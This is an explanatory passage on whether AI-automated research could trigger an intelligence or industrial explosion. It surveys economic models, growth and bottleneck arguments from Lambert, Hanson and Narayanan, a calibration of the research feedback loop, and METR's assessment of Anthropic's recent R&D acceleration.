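Epoch AI has also built a simulation that connects spending on AI with its effects on the economy. *GATE* (2025) models a planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment. The planner can invest in chips, chip factories, data centres, and hardware and software research, as well as in ordinary equipment. The AI investments produce effective compute, which can train more capable AI or run more copies of it. More training lets AI take over a larger share of tasks, and more copies do more work on the tasks it already handles. Both raise output, so the planner can invest more in the next round.

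Unlike the simplest feedback equations, *GATE* includes adjustment costs that make rapid expansion expensive, so the planner cannot multiply the number of chip factories overnight, however profitable they would be. Users can change how much AI depends on human work and the limits on hardware efficiency. They can also make investors uncertain about whether AI will succeed, which should slow investment.

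Some of the model's simplifications probably make growth too fast. Its basic form assumes a planner who knows the future and invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies have to guess and compete. The model also ignores shortages of training data and treats manual and mental work alike, so it cannot show what would happen if AI learned office work long before factory work. Other omissions may make growth too slow, such as productivity gains from new medicines, materials and other research outside AI. The model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting dates.

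### Factories that build factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how industry could expand itself without more human workers. Until now, adding machines has not made growth explode because each machine has needed people to operate it, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could replace almost all skilled labour, they could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power plants.

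This kind of growth depends less on new ideas than the software loop does, because twice as many factories can make twice as many products using the same designs. If the additional AI also makes the factories even slightly more efficient, output more than doubles. Davidson and MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. They expect AI first to direct human workers, then to run machines that can reproduce themselves, and eventually to build things atom by atom, which is the most speculative stage.

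The robots might arrive even if software progress never sustains itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which it doesn't, and training runs stop growing just as AI matches human researchers. They assume that algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and that the computing power for running AI doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this growth would produce more than 300 years of technological progress at the old rate.

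That equation treats thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try an equation in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel, which makes even a century of progress in a decade doubtful. They still think that much progress is more likely than not, partly because AI could plan experiments much more carefully and replace some of them with simulations.

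Estimates of how fast an automated industry could grow vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He explains his method in a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts with government records of what 398 US sectors buy from one another, adds how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, then works out the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvested all its output. In the third part of the series, he allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other faster ways of producing things, which reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months.

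For comparison, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* covers robot makers as they are now.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot production today | About 3 years | Average across types of robot, from Epoch AI |
| Automated factories | About 2.5 years | MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, in which factories copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them make copies |
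| Fully automated economy, current methods | About 1 year | Binder's estimate from US industry data |
| Fully automated economy, faster methods | 4 to 8 months | Binder's central estimate |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Less than a week | A biological comparison from MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Fruit flies show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but they are weak evidence about factories, because the flies don't have to make chips and already have everything they need to reproduce.

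MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid robot costs about 100,000 dollars and, by working almost around the clock, might do five times as much as an employee earning 50,000 dollars a year. After 25,000 dollars in running costs, it would earn back its price in less than six months. The payback would be this fast only while robots are scarce, because competition among a growing number of them would push down what employers pay for the work.

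### The years it takes to build a plant

One objection is that factories and power plants take years to build, whatever AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual time at one to three years, not counting permits. If the economy doubled every year, it would quadruple in the two years it might take to build a plant. Builders would have to start enough plants for that larger economy using only the materials and machines available when work begins. If the economy doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold in the same two years. Delays therefore matter more the faster the economy grows, as Binder acknowledges.

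Individual parts can also be scarce. Epoch AI says robot production can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. It also estimates that suppliers make enough high-precision reducers, gears used in robot joints, for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times as many as are made now. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but 500,000 is still tiny compared with the number of human workers. Advanced chips could be a tighter limit. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong suggested that doubling chip production every year could be very hard with current technology, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion likely.

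MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that construction times can fall. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, and robots could work through the night. They also expect countries to loosen their permit rules, because any country that did so could outgrow the rest. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

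These replies make a permanent halt unlikely, but they don't show that fast growth would begin quickly. Even if a country waived its own permits, a shortage of the specialised machines that chip factories need could still delay growth. Binder's growth rates also apply to an economy already organised to expand as fast as possible, whereas much of today's economy produces consumer goods and services. The person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the EA Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

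### A slower start and a higher ceiling

If acceleration needs chips and factories, it would probably start gradually. People would have to build the first capable robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct them. The first new factories would take years to affect the supply of computing power, so AI might match human researchers well before any sustained acceleration in progress.

Effective compute could then grow by about 11 more orders of magnitude than on existing chips, according to Forethought's rough estimate of the limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people could increase the world's energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. With current solar panels, this would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in known and expected deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse count on better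 mining or replacement materials to make up the difference.

The gains would also go to more companies and countries. An AI developer would have to buy from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, power companies and robot manufacturers, which could raise their prices or refuse to sell. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could make their economies grow faster by forcing people to save more or by ignoring environmental rules.

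People outside the AI companies would see more of the change as it happened. Output would have to rise early to pay for the next round of chips and factories, and people would notice new power plants. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to replace workers on a large scale before growth becomes explosive, so public opinion about AI could change long before then. But economic statistics might understate the physical change. US farming became vastly more productive during the twentieth century, yet it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of GDP because there is a limit to how much people will spend on food. Cheap manufactured goods could likewise become a smaller share of GDP even as factories made far more of them.

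## The view that the speed-up stays narrow or fades

AI could take over more and more of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. People often merge three separate reasons for expecting this: extra AI researchers may add less and less, AI's new skills may stay narrow, or the parts of training that AI can't improve may hold back the rest. Evidence against one may not count against the others. For example, automated research could work well and still produce AI that is good at little besides research.

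### Losses that grow with the number of agents

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that runaway self-improvement requires models that keep building better models, gains that grow with each generation, and no friction that slows the process. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but he thinks friction will increase as companies add more computing power and more autonomous AI agents. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

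Some of this friction arises because the research that AI does well is narrow. Agents can already run experiments to lower a single measure of a model's errors, and Andrej Karpathy released a tool called autoresearch to do this. But a lower error score doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many improvements to work together. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, software that designs AI models automatically, but it never changed his own work.

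Running more agents at once also brings smaller and smaller gains. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and someone has to find useful work for them. Lambert thinks a researcher benefits greatly from three or four agents, and that some people can make use of 30 or 40, but that few could think of 300 tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and one worker has to do the rest, then:

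**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)**

Suppose agents can divide 90 per cent of the work on a research project among themselves, while the other 10 per cent depends on one person's judgement. Ten agents would make the project 5.3 times as fast, a hundred 9.2 times and a thousand 9.9 times, but no number of agents could make it more than ten times as fast.

That limit rises if AI takes over some of the judgement too. If only 5 per cent of the project depended on one person, the maximum speed-up would be 20-fold. Lambert replies that AI managers would soon have the same trouble finding enough useful tasks. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets a company's computing power, but he considers this a minor obstacle.

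In the equation for research returns, duplicated effort lowers λ and growing complexity raises β, so Lambert is in effect predicting a low r. He doesn't estimate r, and his forecast is hard to test because he doesn't say what would grow linearly. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by a roughly constant amount each time effective compute doubled, according to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Linear growth on the index could therefore still mean exponential growth in effective compute.

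METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence on both sides. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR estimates that benchmark scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The gap could arise because much of the gain in individual productivity does not carry through to overall progress, or because the self-reports were exaggerated. The benchmark estimate also covers a whole year, and staff had weaker models for most of it.

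METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which counts against Lambert's view. However, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even without losses, each round of improvement takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can become infinite by a finite date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. But if each round took a month, and successive rounds multiplied capabilities by 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI would be 1,024 times as capable after four months. Growth would be faster than exponential, though capabilities would remain finite at every date. Ruling out infinite capabilities therefore doesn't show that progress will stay near its trend.

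### Skill at mathematics and skill at other jobs

In November 2026, Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the speed-up would stay narrow. He imagines a country that trains people only in mathematics. It might do quite well if it gave its best students the most important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard tasks well. But it wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world wants little of it.

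Hanson doubts that AI would resemble those versatile students. He thinks smart people use the same large stock of inherited methods as everyone else, and that their brains mostly work faster and more reliably. If he is right, there is no small set of tricks for learning anything quickly that AI could acquire through mathematics, so developers would have to put a lot of work into each of many fields.

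Hanson attributes AI's rapid gains in mathematics and programming largely to how easily a computer can check the results. Physical work is harder to check, and simulations of it have so far brought only limited gains. He also says AI has made little headway in most other jobs. If AI had made programmers much more productive, he would expect their total pay (the number of workers times their wages) to have risen noticeably, and he says it hasn't.

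This economic evidence is weak. A reader replied that coding agents had been clearly useful for only about a year, and that most employers hadn't yet gone through an annual review or hiring plan since adapting to them. Hanson also writes that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, but two months earlier Cunningham and colleagues put its growth at around threefold a year. If AI has had little effect on other jobs, that may be because employers have barely started using it, whatever its abilities.

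Cunningham and colleagues turn the idea of narrow progress into a model by splitting AI capabilities in two. Narrow capability, C₁, helps to improve algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, raises economic output. Better algorithms can increase both, but only C₁ speeds up the search for still better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, can therefore accelerate even if C₂ doesn't, because:

**growth rate of C₂ = elasticity of C₂ to A × growth rate of A**

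Suppose new ideas per year rise in proportion to A^1.2, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rate of *A* rises in proportion to A^0.2. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capability, C₂, to *A* falls in proportion to A^−0.3. Once algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they improve about four times as fast as they did at the start, but each one per cent improvement adds only about an eighth as much to broad capability. Broad capability then grows about half as fast as it did at the start, even though AI research has sped up.

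Cunningham and colleagues call the exponent −0.3 in this example a "superelasticity", because it describes how an elasticity changes. Broad capability accelerates only if the strength of the research feedback plus the superelasticity exceeds 1. Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so broad capability does not accelerate. They suggest that the superelasticity could be negative if AI surpassed people at improving algorithms, the kind of well-defined problem that computers already handle well, but a lack of data held it back in practical work.

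Their best guess from the available data is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because capability scores have risen steadily with effective compute. This is some evidence against the narrow view, but it comes from benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear answers. METR's finding has the same limitation, since the doubled pace applies to "well-specified tasks", as Dean Ball quotes it in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Hanson could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still expect most jobs to change slowly.

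The division into two capabilities is also a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A narrow acceleration might cover much of mathematics and software as well as AI research, which would be enough to matter economically.

### Spurts that end at the unimproved parts

AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary for producing a model. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency is given by:

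**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

Suppose producing a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes. If AI makes the second process a hundred times as efficient but doesn't change the first, the second takes 0.5 units and the first still takes 50. The total is 50.5 units, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled.

| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first process | Cost of the second process | Total cost | Overall improvement | Gain from improving the second process by another 1% |
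|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | None | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |

At first, improving the second process makes the whole model noticeably cheaper to produce. That yields better AI, which improves the second process further, so progress can accelerate for a while. But the benefit of each further improvement shrinks almost to nothing, and the acceleration ends unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

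The size of the spurt depends on what AI is good at improving. If the second process had accounted for 90 of the 100 units, the same hundredfold improvement would have cut the total to 10.9 and made training about nine times as efficient. The formula works like Amdahl's law, but the bottleneck here is in the training process itself, so even an unlimited number of perfectly organised agents could not remove it if none of them could improve the first process.

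A spurt can also end because a process can't be improved much further. Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on chips, can at most double in speed if they already run at 50 per cent of maximum efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster or getting better results from them. They expect less help with new architectures, the basic designs of models, because testing those takes many.

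In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This fits a process in which AI improves some parts and people still have to improve the rest. But McCandlish adds that METR thinks the pace could increase further.

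It is harder to say whether Anthropic's recent doubling is a spurt. Hanson notes that some people see it as a one-time jump, while others point to flawed benchmarks or a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. Such a jump may have happened before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

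Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in the score with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace of progress, but that the newer internal models don't. The internal models make a brief jump less likely, but they can't rule out a spurt of a year or two, which would look much like a lasting speed-up until it ended.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that people should not think of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, and the essay counts electricity and the internet as examples.

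Their position on self-improvement has become more cautious. In 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual slow spread of technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He thinks companies may achieve some form of self-improvement, but he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

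The effect would depend on what such a company's AI could do. It might try thousands of small changes to a model and keep those that work, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training). Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI research. Narayanan expects self-improvement to raise speed and efficiency in the near term because these are easy to measure. He thinks creativity will lag because nobody knows how to test it properly, though he presents these explanations as hypotheses.

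He also distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, from AI that transforms the economy, and from superintelligence, and says none of these implies any of the others. Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

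Even where AI does most of the tasks in a job, people may limit the pace. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. In a note from September 2026, he predicts that people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He considers this bottleneck useful because it keeps people in control, and he suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops, in which AI develops its successors without people.

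The case for slow adoption is stronger than the case for limited AI. Factory owners took 40 years to make full use of electricity because they had to rearrange their factories and retrain their workers. But capable AI, unlike electric motors, could help companies plan their own reorganisation. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would also do little to slow a software explosion inside an AI company.

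### How narrow progress could become broad

A narrow AI system might discover a method that makes its successors broadly capable. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that optimizes only for higher benchmark scores but finds an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes a similar argument in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). According to this argument, today's systems may have limited imagination, but they could draw on enough human ideas to quickly build and test systems very unlike themselves.

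This is a serious objection because developers can measure how well a system learns. They could give it an unfamiliar task and count how many examples it needs to learn it. An AI system that is good at raising test scores could then search for better learning methods, even if it knew little about medicine, management or construction.

Hanson bets that no small set of methods would have such wide benefits. One way of training language models produced skill at many tasks, which might seem to prove him wrong, but he attributes AI's skill at writing essays to the huge amount of human writing in its training data. Many jobs don't have a comparable amount of data. Narayanan points out that some of the knowledge in professions such as medicine and law isn't written down, so people would first have to make it available to AI. A system that learned quickly would need less data, but it would still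 need access to the work.

The dispute is therefore about whether better general learning methods exist and whether AI can find them using the tests it already has. If it can, a narrow speed-up might soon broaden. Lambert doubts that AI will make the necessary conceptual leaps soon. He expects it to get much better at improving existing methods, but worries that this won't produce new kinds of AI, such as models that learn continually.

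### A passing jump and slow adoption

Progress near the recent trend would still be fast. Naam expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, even without an intelligence explosion. Lambert thinks AI could become good enough to replace most remote workers, though he expects its uneven abilities to make direct replacement uncommon.

A temporary speed-up would bring AI milestones forward by less than a lasting one. If AI progress ran at double speed for one year and then returned to normal, a milestone ten years away would arrive one year early.

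Spurts could also make it harder for a company to stay far ahead. In the cost example, a leader that improved the second process a hundredfold would be only 9 per cent more efficient overall than a rival that improved it tenfold. Hanson expects less disruption if many companies offer similarly good AI programmers, but he warns that one AI system far ahead in military and security programming could upset the balance of power. Even without a runaway, the number of competitors could stay small. Lambert already sees two or three companies forming an oligopoly, because they have both the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

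The economic effects would be very uneven at first. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and helping to create new materials while messier fields advance slowly. Hanson thinks even an explosion in AI's mathematical and programming ability would take decades to affect most of the economy. He doesn't want policy to rely on that estimate, so he proposes requiring AI companies to carry insurance for about $100 billion of damage per event. Insurers that feared a disaster would charge premiums high enough to slow the companies down.

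Narayanan expects economic change to continue for decades even if models stop improving. Companies would still have to connect existing AI to their other systems, make it reliable and reorganise their work around it.

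## How strong the feedback is today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a better model has to raise research productivity for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to make research about 15 per cent more productive, but recent models have added only about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, though several of their inputs are uncertain enough to reverse that conclusion. Their estimate predates METR's November report on Anthropic, which suggests that AI is already speeding up progress more than many people thought.

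### Following one point around the loop

Suppose a new model scores one ECI point more than the last. It makes researchers more productive, their work makes algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms raise the score of the next model. If the next model gains more than one point as a result, progress speeds up without any extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

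**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research (r) is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is 1.

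The last number, 6.5, comes from comparing the ECI scores of past models with the computing power used to train them. It means that doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

The middle number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for 1 times 6.5 times this number to exceed 1. One more ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

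Cunningham and colleagues compare recent models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported producing four times as much with AI. Growth of 9 per cent per point, compounded over those 16 points, would multiply output by four, while growth of 15 per cent per point would multiply it by about nine.

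If each ECI point raises productivity by 9 per cent, it leads to only a little over half a point in the next round, so the feedback would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimated in September that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Much of the difference could come from the choice of survey. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the feedback would have to be about three and a half to seven times as strong to sustain itself.

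### Inputs that could reverse the answer

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. The threefold yearly gain covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. ECI scores also reflect what developers do after pretraining, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process. The table shows how the threshold changes with these and other values. The fivefold growth in research effort is hypothetical.

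| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |

If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would already exceed it. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises. They infer the growth in research effort from the number of staff and chips at AI companies, but not all staff are researchers, and no company publishes how much it spends on running AI for its own research.

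Cunningham and colleagues consider 6.5 the best-measured of the three numbers. But it might be too high for algorithms, because some algorithmic advances have helped large models much more than small ones. A company that stopped increasing the computing power it uses to train models might therefore gain less from better algorithms than companies have in the past.

The 9 per cent combines figures for different models. The fourfold gain is for people using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The 9 per cent also describes how much more people produce. People are only one input to research, so if experiments take as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by less. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

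However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may raise productivity by more per point. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last five, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last five points would have added about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

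They also describe another way to estimate the middle number, which gives a much lower value. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much to a company as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of its AI. But research needs other things besides copies of the AI. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI shows how much its research would gain from more copies. If that share is a tenth, one more ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, the company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower. This is also a rough guide, because the 15 to 30 per cent figure combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

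In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The company would hardly have made this change if it didn't find the agents useful, so the middle number has probably risen. But the agents also add to research effort. Unless algorithms have begun to improve faster as well, each unit of effort now achieves less, which lowers r.

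In a METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which the surveys and tests below are meant to measure.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Respondents had to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat smaller.

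The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had answered informal Slack polls without much thought.

Even if the October figure were accurate, the feedback might still be too weak. A twelvefold gain would be almost exactly enough to reach the threshold if it were spread over 16 ECI points, but the newest internal model is presumably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be smaller.

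Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed why on LessWrong. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, making coding instant would double both the number of projects and the amount of code. On those assumptions, an eightfold increase means researchers now use much more code per project. One reader described testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before.

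### What AI can do when someone measures it

Anthropic gives each new model the same programming test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

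In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about 18,000 dollars of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

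Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These scores overstate the models' ability because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. Another copy of Claude also judged the answers. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

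In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The index shows that people are handing over larger pieces of work, but Claude could lead a quarter of the research without making it much faster.

None of these results can be used directly in the calibration. An agent that makes one program run 52 times as fast may barely speed up the arrival of the next model, because training that model involves many other steps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' own reports show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

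It would be more useful to know how much further agents get when a company spends more on them. An agent might find every easy improvement with the first thousand dollars and almost nothing with the next ten thousand. Cunningham and colleagues list such quickly diminishing returns among the best evidence against a lasting acceleration. In July 2026, METR researchers measured agents' ability in terms of spending, using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly.

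AI may also be improving more slowly at real work inside AI companies than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

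If Naam is right, the ECI may exaggerate how much more useful each new model is to researchers. His argument uses very little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so OpenAI's slow growth and Anthropic's fast growth could both be real.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's report is the best outside evidence so far, because its staff could see what had happened to Anthropic's models as well as what employees believed. They worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic declined a few of METR's data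 requests.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR's staff think the pace has roughly doubled, but say they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

These estimates are higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of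 at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its later figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters in practice. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

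METR's finding makes it harder to argue that the time researchers save never leads to better models. It may also understate how much faster algorithms are improving. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew about 4.5-fold, in line with estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Algorithms would then have accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the rise in ECI scores. If compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast.

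But METR's finding doesn't show that the feedback has passed the 15 per cent threshold. METR measured how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, whereas the threshold depends on how much more the next improvement will add. So the September conclusion still holds as a rough estimate, though the evidence that AI is speeding up research no longer comes mainly from staff's own reports.

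### Whether AI caused the doubling

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but it thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The shift to reasoning models is a likely candidate. Epoch AI found that these models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning could therefore have produced a doubling like Anthropic's even without AI systems helping with the research.

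In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the recent acceleration came from training models to reason, not from coding agents. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry in 2025, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic might have done so later because it started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

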